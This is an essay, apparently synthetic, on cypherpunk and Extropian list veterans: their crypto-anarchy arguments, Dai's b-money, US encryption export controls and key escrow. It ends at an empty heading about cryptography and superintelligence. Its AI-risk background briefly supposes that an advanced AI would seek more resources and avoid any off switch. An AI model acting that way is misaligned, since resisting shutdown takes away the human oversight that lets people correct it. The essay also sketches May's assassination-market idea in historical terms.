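# Cypherpunk and Extropian mailing-list veterans on AI risk and state control

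## The two mailing lists and the people who were on both

The cypherpunks and the Extropians were two online communities of the 1990s, each built around an e-mail list. Cypherpunks wanted to protect privacy and limit state power by spreading strong cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Extropians favoured life extension, machine intelligence and free markets, and spent much of their time on technologies that did not exist yet. Both lists drew programmers with libertarian leanings, and some people posted to both.

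A few of those people later wrote about the dangers of artificial intelligence. One is Wei Dai, a programmer whose 1998 proposal for electronic money, b-money, preceded Bitcoin by a decade. Another was Hal Finney, who wrote privacy software and was the first person to receive bitcoin. In the 1990s their circle held that governments could not control cryptography and should not try. Most proposals for controlling AI today rely on governments, and the veterans of the two lists disagree about them.

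### AI risk, AI pauses and chip controls

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a similar catastrophe. The usual argument starts from a feedback loop in which a machine good enough at designing machines can build a better one, which can do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1959. The novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word Singularity for a predicted point at which machines smarter than people drive change faster than people can foresee. A machine beyond that point would pursue whatever goals it had, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch. People worried about this therefore emphasise alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. Sceptics doubt that the loop would run so fast, or that one system would get so far ahead of the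 others. A more political worry is that a government or company with obedient AI could dominate everyone else.

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI. The idea of stopping is older than computers. Samuel Butler recommended giving up machine technology in *Darwin among the Machines* in 1863. A modern pause needs a definition of what has to stop, such as training runs above a certain amount of computation, as well as a way to detect violations and someone with the power to punish them. Supporters want the time for alignment research. Opponents reply that a pause rewards whoever breaks it, and that the inspectors and police it requires are themselves a danger.

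Chip controls are limits on the sale, export or remote use of the processors needed to train and run advanced AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, and only a handful of firms can make them, so a government can require a licence before a shipment leaves the country. Controls can also cover remote use because customers abroad can rent the same processors over the internet without importing any. States can use these controls to hold back a rival. They could also use them to enforce a pause, because an inspector who knows where the chips are has a fair idea of who could be training which models.

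### How the lists began and how they kept order

The Extropians came first. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, traces it to *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T.O. Morrow launched in 1988 with a print run of 50. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space travel, alternative social systems and "uploading", the copying of a mind onto a computer. The e-mail list followed in 1991. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, More (2001) confirmed to later subscribers that Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, had started it.

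The cypherpunks formed in September 1992 around meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area, and their mailing list opened the next month. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, was a founder and by far the group's most productive writer. On Thanksgiving Day that year, he introduced the new list to subscribers of the Extropians' older list. May (1992), in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*, told them that about a hundred people had subscribed, some of them journalists and some with military addresses. They discussed digital cash, the encryption program PGP and anonymous remailers, which are servers that strip the sender's name from an e-mail before passing it on. Finney and Eric Hughes, the list's administrator, had already built a remailer. May also wrote that several Extropians were active on the new list, and he described the Extropians' list to the cypherpunks as a place to discuss politics, the future,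 uploading and transhumanism.

The two lists also overlapped socially. Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited members of both lists to his house in Cupertino the night before the first Extropian conference, in the spring of 1994. The groups shared some reading too. May thought Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* described the cypherpunks better than any cyberpunk fiction did, because its hackers survive by hiding their legal identities from the state. The novella was a favourite of the privacy movement, and its villain turns out to be a rogue artificial intelligence from the National Security Agency.

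The cypherpunks' mailing list was unmoderated. A subscriber sent a message to one address, and the host computer copied it to everyone on the list. The host was toad.com, a machine belonging to John Gilmore, one of the early members. *The Cyphernomicon*, May's (1994) long guide to the group, put the membership at 500 to 700 and the traffic at 30 to 60 messages a day. The group had no charter or agenda, and as far as May knew, nobody had ever been thrown off the list. Subscribers who disliked a poster could delete the messages or pay somebody to filter them. May admitted that the list was less leaderless than it looked, since the people who ran toad.com could have blocked a subscriber in an extreme case.

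The Extropians instead governed their list with a legal code. May's *Extropians Justice* (1994) quotes Ray Cromwell, who helped write the list's software, on how the system worked. Traffic had reached 150 to 300 messages a day, most of it from a handful of people. A member who felt insulted could press charges, and three warnings cost the offender the right to post for one to three days. Members were also supposed to settle stubborn disputes by betting on them. May, who had been on the list, thought the code caused dozens of quarrels by inviting people to prosecute each other. The bets mostly ended in arguments about terms. He could remember only one that had more or less worked, which involved the economist Robin Hanson.

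Cromwell thought things had calmed down since, and they had. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, NetSurfer (1994) forwarded a count of 24 messages from 23 May to 3 June 1994. It is hard to tell whether the rules caused the change, because May and Metzger, two of the heaviest posters, had both left the list by early 1994, according to May (1996) in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*.

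The cypherpunks also split, even though their list had no rules. In *Swan song*, Metzger (1996) quit that October because he could no longer find the cryptography among the chatter, and promised a replacement that he would run "very tightly". A few months later Gilmore and another member, Sandy Sandfort, introduced moderation on the original list. May unsubscribed within an hour of reading the news, according to his *My Departure, Moderation, and "Ownership of the List"* (1997). Metzger and May shared most of their politics, but Metzger left because he wanted a more tightly run list, and May left because he objected to moderation. May later came back, and in *Re: Cypherpunks @ssz.com* (1999) he was writing to a version of the list that ran on another machine. When Gilmore closed the toad.com address, LinuxSecurity carried a comment in which May named five other sites that had taken over the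 traffic.

### What survives in the archives

Several websites hold copies of the cypherpunk messages from 1992 to 1998, with one gap from March to July 1995, probably caused by an archiving fault. The gap seems to affect records of individual members too. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which lists mainly the threads Dai began, has eight on the cypherpunks list between 12 January and 10 February 1995 and then nothing there until 6 September. He may have been busy, but the gap in the archive is at least as good an explanation.

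The Extropian record is worse for the early years, which matter most. Early subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private, and the public copies start only in 1996. Dai put a mirror of those later messages online because the site hosting them blocked search engines. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a browsing tool that links to Dai's copy, covers about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Its maker has since added the successor list, which brings the total to 256,000 messages. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* dates the start of the official archive for that successor, now called ExI-Chat, to October 2003.

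May and Metzger were therefore Extropians only in years for which no public archive exists. The surviving messages from that period are mostly ones that somebody copied to the cypherpunks list, as May did with his Thanksgiving message. Anyone looking for what the two men thought about machine intelligence in 1992 or 1993 has to rely mostly on these copies, and people were less likely to forward a discussion of uploading than a discussion of wiretaps.

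### Jarvis's study of the cypherpunks

Craig Jarvis, a security strategist who was then completing a doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, used the cypherpunk archive to find out who the cypherpunks were. The archive contains over 98,000 posts from at least a thousand contributors, but a core of around 200 wrote most of them. Jarvis profiled 40 people. He chose some because they were the most active, and others, who posted less, because they mattered to the group's ideas or history or linked it to the wider digital rights movement. He picked them by analysing the first nine months of the archive (about 4,500 posts), sampling later threads on privacy and reading the secondary literature. He then filled in their biographies from personal websites and LinkedIn.

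The people Jarvis found were older and more settled than the name "cypherpunk" suggests. The 22 whose age he could establish or estimate were 33.7 years old on average at the start of 1993. Of the 36 whose location he could establish, only Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, lived outside the United States, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between the two coasts. Jarvis counted 35 technologists, 23 cryptographers and a surprising number of lawyers.

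Of the 40, 26 had declared a political position on the list, and most of the sample were libertarians. Few called themselves anarchists, although May's writing, which supplied most of the group's doctrine, was openly anarchist. In 1993 May guessed that half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth was liberal or leftist, with the rest unknown. Prominent dissenters included Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP and came out of the anti-nuclear movement, and the engineer Phil Karn, who wrote in 1992 that the more anarchist ideas made him a little uncomfortable. Karn wanted privacy and had no interest in overthrowing anybody. Jarvis concludes that May's ideology represents the community broadly but not entirely.

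Jarvis's sample is useful for describing the people who set the tone, but it cannot give percentages for the whole membership. He chose the 40 accounts deliberately, partly for their ideological importance, which favours people with strong opinions, and the sample leaves out subscribers who only read. Six of the accounts were pseudonyms, and one person could have run two of them. May estimated that under a tenth of the list wrote serious code, while nearly nine in ten of Jarvis's sample were technologists. These figures measure slightly different things, but most of the gap arises because May was describing the whole list and Jarvis its influential members. The study also doesn't cover how many cypherpunks were Extropians, or what they thought about AI.

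### Who was on both lists

A person counts as a veteran of both lists if they posted to each under their name and later wrote publicly about AI. Cromwell says the Extropians expelled a subscriber, James Donald, for forging headers to make a message seem to come from Metzger, so a single post is weaker evidence than a long run of them. The table applies the test to the seven people most often linked with both groups.

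| Person | Cypherpunks list | Extropians list | Role in digital money | Later venue | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | August 1994 to November 1998 | September 1997 to August 2003 | Proposed b-money | SL4, then LessWrong | Yes |
| Hal Finney | From 1992 | Dates uncertain | First recipient of bitcoin | Overcoming Bias, LessWrong | Yes, Extropian side from a secondary source |
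| Nick Szabo | April 1993 | April 1993 | Designed bit gold, a forerunner of Bitcoin | His blog, Unenumerated | Yes, on one shared message |
| Tim May | 1992 to early 1997, and again by 1999 | Mid-1992 to January 1994 | Promoted untraceable digital cash | Later hosts of the cypherpunks list | Yes |
| Perry Metzger | About 1992 to October 1996 | 1991 to about early 1994 | Founded the Cryptography list, where Bitcoin first appeared | X | Yes |
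| Robin Hanson | August 1994 | By January 1994 | None | Overcoming Bias | Doubtful: a visitor to the cypherpunks |
| Mark Miller | No signed post known | No signed post known | None | Foresight Institute | Unconfirmed |

Wei Dai's case is the best documented. The opening summary of *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* ends his cypherpunk years in 1996, but its entries show him announcing b-money to the list on 26 November 1998. By then he had been writing to the Extropians for over a year, including a thread on the Singularity in his first week. He later posted on SL4, a mailing list of the 2000s, and LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. Much of the early argument about AI risk took place on those two.

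May spent 19 months on the Extropians list and left in January 1994, so he joined around June 1992, some months before the cypherpunks existed. He clearly meets the membership part of the test for inclusion here, but his case is weakest on the last part because he built up no separate body of writing about AI.

The evidence that Szabo was on both lists is *Wiretapping chip* (Szabo 1993), his talking points against the Clipper chip. Clipper was a US government plan for key escrow, in which an authorised party keeps a copy of decryption keys for government use. Szabo addressed the message to the Extropians and it survives in the cypherpunk archive, so it reached both lists, though someone else may have forwarded it. May also knew him as the owner of a small side list on related subjects. Finney was certainly a cypherpunk, and CryptoCoinsNews, a secondary source, reports that he, Szabo and Dai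 took part in the Extropians' discussions of cryptography.

Hanson was an Extropian and, at most, an occasional cypherpunk. In *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates*, Hanson (1994) asked the cypherpunks list to help him update an article on whether wiretaps were worth their cost, saying that as a first-year graduate student he had not kept up with the subject. May called him "sometimes of this list", which seems about right. Hanson technically meets the test, but it would be a stretch to explain anything he says about AI by his time as a cypherpunk.

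The evidence that Miller, a computer scientist, was a member is weaker still. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) names him as an Extropian, but it summarises an essay that a former administrator of the list wrote from memory decades later, and that writer presents his own work as the movement's continuation. It is safer to treat Miller as close to both groups than as a member of either.

None of the other early Bitcoin contributors who look like candidates clearly qualifies. Ray Dillinger, who checked parts of Bitcoin's code before its release, comes close. In *Interview with Ray Dillinger* (2018), he says that he read the cypherpunks list as a student, found its "strident political ideologues" annoying (he names Finney as one) and went on to work in AI, but he has no known Extropian posts. Donald was on both lists and left the Extropian list with *Goodbye* (Donald, 1996), six days after Metzger,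 but he has no established public writing on AI. Adam Back, whose hashcash scheme Bitcoin adapted, and Zooko Wilcox, who later founded the cryptocurrency Zcash, were both cypherpunks with no known Extropian posts.

The group is too small to show that cypherpunk politics leads to any particular view of AI, and everyone in it was chosen because they went on to write about AI. They can be compared to some extent with people who had only one of the two backgrounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, was an Extropian. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how institutes like these had found their founders and money, and a year later he co-founded an institute to work on machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, was also on the list. Neither became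 known as a cypherpunk, so where Dai or Finney agrees with them about the danger, the more likely source of the agreement is their shared Extropian background.

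## The 1990s argument that cryptography could put people beyond state control

The cypherpunks' plan for dealing with governments relied little on laws. Civil-liberties groups in Washington were trying to persuade Congress to leave encryption alone. Many cypherpunks expected persuasion to fail eventually, and wanted programmers instead to write software that would make the government's wishes irrelevant. The most ambitious goal was crypto-anarchy, in which cryptography makes online dealings untraceable, so that no government can control them by force.

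### Tools instead of laws

In February 1995, the list was busy with several bills before Congress. Dai (1995), in *law vs technology*, suggested stepping back. He assumed, "perhaps incorrectly", that most cypherpunks believed every government sooner or later tries to reduce its subjects' freedom. On this view, cypherpunks should stop trying to talk the present government out of it and build remailers and electronic cash that would make the attempt fail. Lobbying was useful only if it delayed the crackdown until these tools were mature and widely used.

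Dai had another argument for readers with a kinder view of governments. Many people were already lobbying through groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, while few were writing tools, so an extra hour of work on cryptography probably did more good than an extra hour of lobbying. This much more modest claim can be true even if lobbying works, but it stops being true once enough people are programming. Dai's e-mail signature under the post traced the growth of complexity from atoms through brains and computer networks to artificial intelligence and "group minds".

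The stronger claim, that tools could make control fail, relies on two properties of software. One is that a copy costs almost nothing, whereas somebody has to make and ship each rifle or processor. When the list discussed a possible ban on encryption in 1997, a poster using the name Monty Cantsin pointed out in *Re: sooner or later* that people still made LSD and grew marijuana despite the law, and code spreads more easily than either. If one country tolerated encryption, or was too corrupt to stop it, programmers there could supply everyone else.

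The other property is that encrypting a message takes far less computation than breaking the encryption. A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret string of bits. An eavesdropper who knows no shortcut has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys while adding very little work for the user's computer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Trying every 128-bit key would take the same machine about 10²² years. May (1994) wrote in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* that all the computing power in the universe could not break strong cryptography. He was right about guessing keys, but nobody had proved that the ciphers had no shortcuts, and a spy could still get the message without breaking the cipher by stealing a key or planting a microphone.

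May also asked what a government would have to do to stop people from using encryption. He described the network as computers joined by links, and considered which computers and links the police could inspect. If they can inspect every link but not people's own computers, users can still encrypt messages at home or hide them inside ordinary-looking files, which leaves their communication about as private as if the links were closed to the police too. To stop this, a government would also have to control nearly all the computers, including those abroad. May concluded that a ban on encryption would require a police state, and he doubted that even a police state could enforce one.

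The cypherpunks applied the same reasoning to smaller problems, such as junk e-mail. In *hashcash spam prevention & firewalls*, Back (1997) wanted to make the sender's computer solve a puzzle that took about 20 seconds and that the receiver could check almost instantly. A person sending one message would barely notice, but a million messages would take 231 days of computing. Back feared that politicians would otherwise introduce something like a driving licence for the internet, which would be bad for remailers.

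### The hidden condition

In *cypherpunks and guns*, Dai (1998) wondered why the list talked about guns so much, since individuals could not hope to compete with governments in deadly force unless someone invented a weapon with "very unusual economic properties". He asked why people would need cryptography if guns were enough to defend them.

He is asking whether a technology makes attack or defence easier, which people now call the offence–defence balance. With guns, the side that spends ten times as much usually wins, and that side is the government. Encryption reverses this, since a student with an old computer can send a message that an intelligence agency cannot read. The argument for technology over law therefore works only if one person has the resources to defend themselves and a state lacks the resources to break that defence. A new technology may not meet this condition, and where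 it doesn't, the argument gives no reason to trust tools over laws.

Several subscribers thought Dai had underrated guns. Ryan Lackey replied that with $20,000 of equipment and a few hundred hours of training he could make life very difficult for an occupying squad, and that armed citizens in large enough numbers could defeat an army. Paul Bradley (1998), in *Re: cypherpunks and guns*, agreed about the numbers but complained that the population wasn't motivated. Both were describing a mass uprising, while Dai had been writing about individuals.

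Jonathan Wienke (1998) made a better objection in *Re: cypherpunks and guns*, arguing that effectiveness equals intelligence times force times will, so it is zero if any factor is zero. Strong encryption doesn't help someone who hears the police breaking down the door and has nothing to stop them with. Wienke is right about that situation, but a crypto-anarchist wants to avoid it by keeping the police from learning which door to break down. The protection therefore depends much more on anonymity than on secrecy, and it ends once somebody connects the pseudonym to a person with an address.

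### May's crypto-anarchy

In *Laws, Politics, and Crypto Anarchy*, May (1995) writes that he came to these ideas in 1987, when his friend Phil Salin asked him to review a business plan for a company that would let people buy and sell information over a network. May told him that as an employer he could not let his staff use it. They could sell their expertise to his competitors on company time, or sell the company's secrets, and with the right cryptography he would never find out who had done it. May called this imaginary market BlackNet.

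May released "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in August 1988, deliberately imitating the style of the *Communist Manifesto*, and reprinted it unchanged in *Crypto Anarchy*, a chapter of his *Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994). He predicted that two people would be able to trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names, relying on reputations instead. Governments would lose much of their ability to tax, regulate and keep secrets, as the medieval guilds had lost power to the printing press. May expected governments to cite national security and crime in trying to stop this, and he granted that many of these concerns would be valid, but he thought the technology would spread anyway.

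May predicted in the manifesto that another ten years of faster computers would make the ideas "essentially unstoppable". By December 1994 he was more cautious and did not expect most people to move their lives into cyberspace for at least a few decades. Remailers and encryption worked, but digital cash was the weakest part. Existing experiments were awkward to use, it wasn't clear what anyone could buy with the money, and banking regulators were likely to interfere.

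May's politics went well beyond privacy. He thought democracy had turned into voters picking their neighbours' pockets, and he looked forward to the collapse of the tax system and the end of welfare. His answer to what would happen to poor people was "So?", though he expected some charity. He saw little chance of changing public opinion, which is partly why he liked an approach that didn't need majority support.

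May even opposed laws that protect privacy, including limits on compiling files about people and bans on employers reading staff e-mail. David Mandl, a more left-wing subscriber, disagreed. He was writing from his desk at the bank Bear Stearns, which had just begun to archive all incoming and outgoing messages. His situation shows a gap in the argument. An employee doesn't own the office computer and usually can't choose what runs on it, so a tool that protects people who control their own machines does little for him. The ban on employers reading staff e-mail that May opposed might help him more.

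### How b-money was supposed to work

In late November 1998, Dai proposed a way to supply the missing money. His message to the list, *PipeNet 1.1 and b-money*, described a protocol for payments and contracts between pseudonyms, along with an improved design for an anonymous network. Dai explained in *b-money* that a community of untraceable people cannot use ordinary courts and banks, because these deal only with legal persons. He assumed that every user had a cryptographic key as a pseudonym and signed every message with it. The simpler of his two versions has no banks or servers, and everyone keeps a copy of the same ledger, which lists how much money each pseudonym has.

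Anyone can create new money by solving a hard computational puzzle and broadcasting the solution. Everyone else then credits the solver with units equal to the cost of the computing, measured in standard baskets of goods. In Dai's example, if a puzzle takes 100 hours on the most economical computer, and that much time on it costs three baskets, the solver gets three units.

Suppose Alice solves ten such puzzles and has 30 units, while Carol has 10 left from earlier work. Alice pays Bob 12 units by broadcasting a signed message, and everyone moves that amount from her account to his. Bob then hires Alice to write a program for 4 units, with Carol as arbitrator. Under the contract, the most each could have to pay for breaking it is 10 units for Alice, 6 for Bob and 5 for Carol. Once all three have signed, everyone moves those sums into a separate contract account.

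| Step | Alice | Bob | Carol | Contract account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the puzzles | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Alice pays Bob 12 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| The contract begins | 8 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| Alice delivers and Bob pays her 4 | 22 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Or Alice fails to deliver, Bob pays nothing and she owes him 7 | 11 | 19 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 40 units in every row. Bob can't forge a payment from Alice because he doesn't have her key. Alice can't spend more than she owns, since everyone ignores a payment that would leave a negative balance. The puzzles must have no other use, or people who were solving them anyway would get free money. If Alice breaks the contract, the ledger-keepers can take up to 10 units that she has already handed over, without knowing who or where she is, and the arbitrator has a deposit at stake too.

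These deposits limit the size of the contracts people can make. Someone will keep their word only if the penalty exceeds what they could gain by cheating, so a contract worth a million units needs parties who can lock up about a million units. Courts can enforce large debts against people with few savings by pursuing them for years, but b-money has no way to do this.

Dai called this version impractical because it requires an anonymous broadcast channel that nobody can jam and that reaches everyone at the same time. Suppose Alice has 18 units and sends all 18 to Bob and all 18 to Dave at the same moment. Without such a channel, people who hear of the payment to Bob first will reject the one to Dave, and the others will do the opposite. The protocol has no rule for choosing between the two resulting ledgers. Participants can also disagree about contracts. If the arbitrator can't settle a dispute,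 each participant decides from the evidence what the parties owe, and the protocol doesn't ensure that they all reach the same decision.

In the more practical version, a smaller group of servers keeps the accounts. Bob asks a random selection of them whether Alice's payment went through. If he asks five, the chance that all five are dishonest is about 0.4% when a third of the servers are dishonest, and 13% when two thirds are. Each server posts a deposit, which it can lose if someone proves misconduct. The servers regularly publish their records, so users can check their own balances and confirm that the total doesn't exceed the money ever created. Dai claimed only that this would prevent the servers from permanently inflating the currency at no cost, even if they all colluded. They could still refuse someone's payments, and it isn't clear who would collect their deposits if they all misbehaved.

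Another difficulty was that everybody had to agree on what computing cost, even though computers kept improving and some improvements were secret. In an appendix, Dai proposed an auction instead. The ledger-keepers first decide how much new money to create. People then bid by naming an amount of money and a puzzle of known difficulty, and solve their puzzles. The money goes to those who did the most work per unit of money. If two people bid for the same 10 units of money, one who did 50 units of work beats one who did 40, and the loser gets nothing.

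### Waste, murder and the monopoly of force

Adam Back replied within two weeks with a list of seven problems, which Bitcoin Institute's *Adam Back's b-money critique* summarises. For example, owners of custom hardware could make money more cheaply than everyone else, and people who bought b-money with ordinary currency would reveal their identities. He also noted that a student with access to a campus full of workstations had free computing power. Dai (1998), in *Re: Wei Dei's "b-money" protocol*, answered that a puzzle such a network could solve for free would by definition create no money. The system would need puzzles that are hard to divide among many computers with slow connections, and he wasn't sure any existed.

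Back's broadest complaint was about waste, since the system would use computing power worth as much as all the money in circulation. Bill Stewart, a list regular, was harsher the next year. In *Re: A question about b-money... (fwd)* (Stewart, 1999), he compared the scheme to paying farmers to kill their cattle and said that b-money was worth less than nothing, because it used up computers that could have been doing something useful. Dai thought he could reduce the waste by letting the money gain value over time, so people would need less of it. He expected b-money to be a niche product at most, for people who couldn't or didn't want to use government money. Ten years later, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote to ask him how to cite b-money. Gwern.net reproduces the message in *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*.

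Back had softened his complaint by adding that the waste was probably cheaper than maintaining a "force monopoly" to make transactions traceable. Dai wrote that he now tended to think the government's monopoly of force was "a net benefit", and that things looked bleak in countries without one, such as Russia. He had announced b-money as a step towards making crypto-anarchy practical only eleven days earlier, so he evidently had doubts about a world without effective governments while he was still designing tools for one. He gave the subject only two sentences before returning to monetary policy, so it is hard to say how far his views had moved or when.

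May himself had given the best reason for such doubts, since the manifesto openly predicts markets for assassination and extortion. He argued that hiring a killer is risky mainly because the two sides have to meet, and one of them may be an undercover policeman. With anonymous messages and digital cash they never meet, and an equally anonymous escrow service can hold the money until the victim is dead. The killing itself is still risky for the killer, but the customer runs hardly any risk. May complained that people didn't like to discuss this. In 1988 he described the idea to Eric Drexler, who is known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler was aghast and said it was immoral even to continue working on it.

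May was less reluctant about this than the usual description of it as an admission suggests. He called the killings "extremely dark" in the paper, but in *Crypto Anarchy* he wrote that some people needed killing, including politicians who restricted guns, and thought that the fear of assassination might do politicians good. Jim Bell, another cypherpunk, developed the idea in his essay "Assassination Politics". Wienke thought the essay, together with a stink-bomb attack on tax officials, had mainly made the government more eager to lock Bell up.

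May's main reply to critics was that states had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and contract killers would never come close. Even if the figure is right, it supports crypto-anarchy only if crypto-anarchy could prevent such deaths, and May had no evidence that dictators would kill fewer people if their subjects had untraceable money. He conceded that nobody could speak accurately about the numbers. He also argued that closed doors hide crimes, yet nobody bans doors. This analogy works well as a defence of private messages, but not of a system that collects payments from strangers and passes them to a murderer.

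May also made some practical suggestions, such as using bodyguards, ruining sellers' reputations and flooding the market with fake offers, though he agreed they needed more thought. He said crypto-anarchy was coming whether anyone liked it or not. If so, both Drexler's objection and much of May's own campaigning were pointless.

b-money would have made the problem both better and worse. May expected people who couldn't go to court to enforce contracts as drug dealers do, with the threat of death, and Dai's deposits would have given them a peaceful alternative. But a deposit that an arbitrator releases when a job is done is also what the customer of a contract killer needs, and Dai's proposal has nothing to prevent this use.

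May thought nobody could stop encryption, but he was prepared to stop key escrow, which threatened it. Asked whether people should stop some technologies before deployment, he wrote that his answer used to be mostly no, with nuclear and biological weapons as the only clear exceptions. Government plans for key escrow had made him reconsider, because a system that companies introduced as a voluntary convenience could later become compulsory.

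### The fight over export controls and key escrow

While the cypherpunks were debating this, the US government was trying to keep strong encryption scarce, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Froomkin writes in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that for about two decades a major aim had been to keep strong mass-market cryptography from spreading widely in other countries. Until the end of 1996, most encryption software was on the Munitions List alongside weapons, and the State Department decided who could export it.

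May thought that associating encryption with weapons could be "disastrous" for his side. He wanted cypherpunks to defend it as speech, because speech has much stronger legal protection, while Americans accept that the government may restrict nerve gas and machine guns. But his own *Cyphernomicon* compares cryptography with guns as a means of self-protection and describes it as making people equal, like Samuel Colt's revolver.

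The rules also affected Americans at home, because companies dislike making two versions of a product. Peter Trei, in a 1997 exchange with Carl Ellison, recalled negotiating over a web server whose export version had to use 40-bit keys, which a fast machine can guess in minutes. Lackey complained that the makers of another server had withdrawn its 128-bit security module even from American customers, and blamed the Commerce Department. People who gave software away had less to worry about. In the same month as Trei, Back argued in *Re: Exports and criminalizing crypto* that lifting the controls would not set off an explosion of cypherpunk software, because they hardly hindered it.

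Phil Zimmermann's case showed that giving software away still carried risks. Somebody posted his encryption program, PGP, to the internet in June 1991. Weise (1996) reported in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* that federal prosecutors began to investigate him in 1993, because exporting such software without a licence was a felony. Charles Arthur wrote in The Independent that the maximum sentence was 51 months. Zimmermann denied posting PGP himself. His lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that he had given it to friends as "a political statement" and wanted them to pass it around.

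Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and did not say why. One of them, William Keane, was quoted in a newspaper warning people not to conclude that the internet was now "free for export", and John Young and Declan McCullagh passed the quotation on to the cypherpunks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, congratulated Zimmermann and pointed out that the restrictions had not changed. By then PGP was available all over the world. This fits the cypherpunk argument well, but an argument based on how easily software can be copied tends to leave out what happened to Zimmermann, who spent three years under threat of prison.

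The government's other approach was key escrow, beginning with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During an encrypted phone call, the chip also sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority to listen could get both halves from the agencies, decrypt the block and hear the call. The scheme was voluntary, and few people wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to send a fake block that the chip at the other end would accept.

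Officials then looked for ways to do the same with software. On 15 November 1996, Clinton used *Executive Order 13026* and a memorandum (Clinton, 1996) to move commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The detailed rule, published on 30 December (Federal Register, 1996), kept products designed for the military on the Munitions List. The change relaxed controls less than it appeared to, because Clinton gave the Justice Department a say in licence applications and encryption would go back on the Munitions List if the new controls proved inadequate. The government also offered companies easier exports of 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in key recovery, a newer name for much the same thing as key escrow.

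In September 1997 the threat moved to encryption sold within the United States. Gillmor (1997), in *Encryption-curb complacency is complicity*, described members of Congress rushing towards a law against any encryption that the government couldn't quickly read. Law enforcement officials wanted fast access without the sender or recipient knowing, according to *Encryption* (1997), a law firm's newsletter. Eleven specialists, including John Gilmore, warned in a report quoted by the web standards body W3C that nobody had the experience to build a secure key-recovery system on such a scale. Gilmore also told campaigners to stop calling the plan "mandatory key recovery" and to say "Use cryptography, go to jail" instead.

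### Dai's case for an early ban

Dai responded to the threat of a ban by asking whether delaying it was worth the trouble. His post of 18 September 1997 assumed that a ban was inevitable. Stewart (1997) quoted the post and answered it point by point in *Re: sooner or later*. Dai argued that an early ban would disrupt less, since people had built less that depended on encryption. It would fail to stop encryption, so programmers might as well start working around it. After enough abuses, stolen master keys and court cases, the government would have to lift the ban, so an earlier ban would end earlier. The publicity would then help encryption spread faster than before.

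Stewart thought nearly all of this was wrong. He expected banks and phone companies to design surveillance into whatever they built during a ban, and not to rebuild it when the law changed. Social Security numbers had spread the same way, through thousands of databases that nobody was going to redesign. He also thought time was unusually valuable just then, because a basic patent on public-key cryptography had just expired and others were about to, and he expected a wave of new products within a year or two.

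Other subscribers disputed the idea that bad laws go away. Dai had mentioned the end of Prohibition, but May (1997), in *Re: sooner or later*, thought the war on drugs was a better comparison, because most American adults drank, including influential ones, whereas few used encryption. May added that the drug laws had lasted 25 years despite being very hard to enforce. A subscriber called stonedog, in *Re: sooner or later*, added that enforcement agencies hardly ever shrink.

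Dai (1997), in *Re: sooner or later*, replied that the security agencies were very good at changing politicians' minds, and he doubted that the pro-encryption lobby had ever converted an opponent. Stewart had also worried about what a ban would leave behind. Dai answered that programmers could design their products so that users could swap in proper encryption later, as virus scanners update themselves, but he admitted that the effect on people's habits was harder to predict.

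Stewart had the stronger argument, and it resembled Dai's own from 1995, when Dai valued lobbying because it gave the technology time to spread. If delay gives the tools time to become common, an early ban is worse than a later one. Dai's new position makes sense only if the delay would be too short to matter, which he believed but could not show.

The government did not impose a ban. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that encryption source code was protected speech, much as May had hoped, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export ordinary retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. It also let programmers publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change because they were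 losing sales to foreign competitors. They could also point out that strong encryption was already available abroad, partly because of people like Zimmermann.

The outcome therefore supports the argument for tools, but it counts against Dai's low opinion of lobbying, which had achieved more than delay. It also gives little support to May's larger prediction. May had written that society faced a choice between surveillance and freedom with "nothing in the middle", but most democracies have been in the middle since 2000, with citizens who use strong encryption every day and still pay taxes.

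## Wei Dai: from b-money to support for a long AI pause

In 1995 Dai assumed that every government sooner or later tries to reduce its subjects' freedom. By April 2024 he supported an AI pause, which would probably require governments to stop people from running certain programs on their own machines. By his own account, he was already worried about superintelligent machines before he became a cypherpunk, and his views since then have changed mostly on what technology can do.

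### Cryptography as a defence against superintelligence

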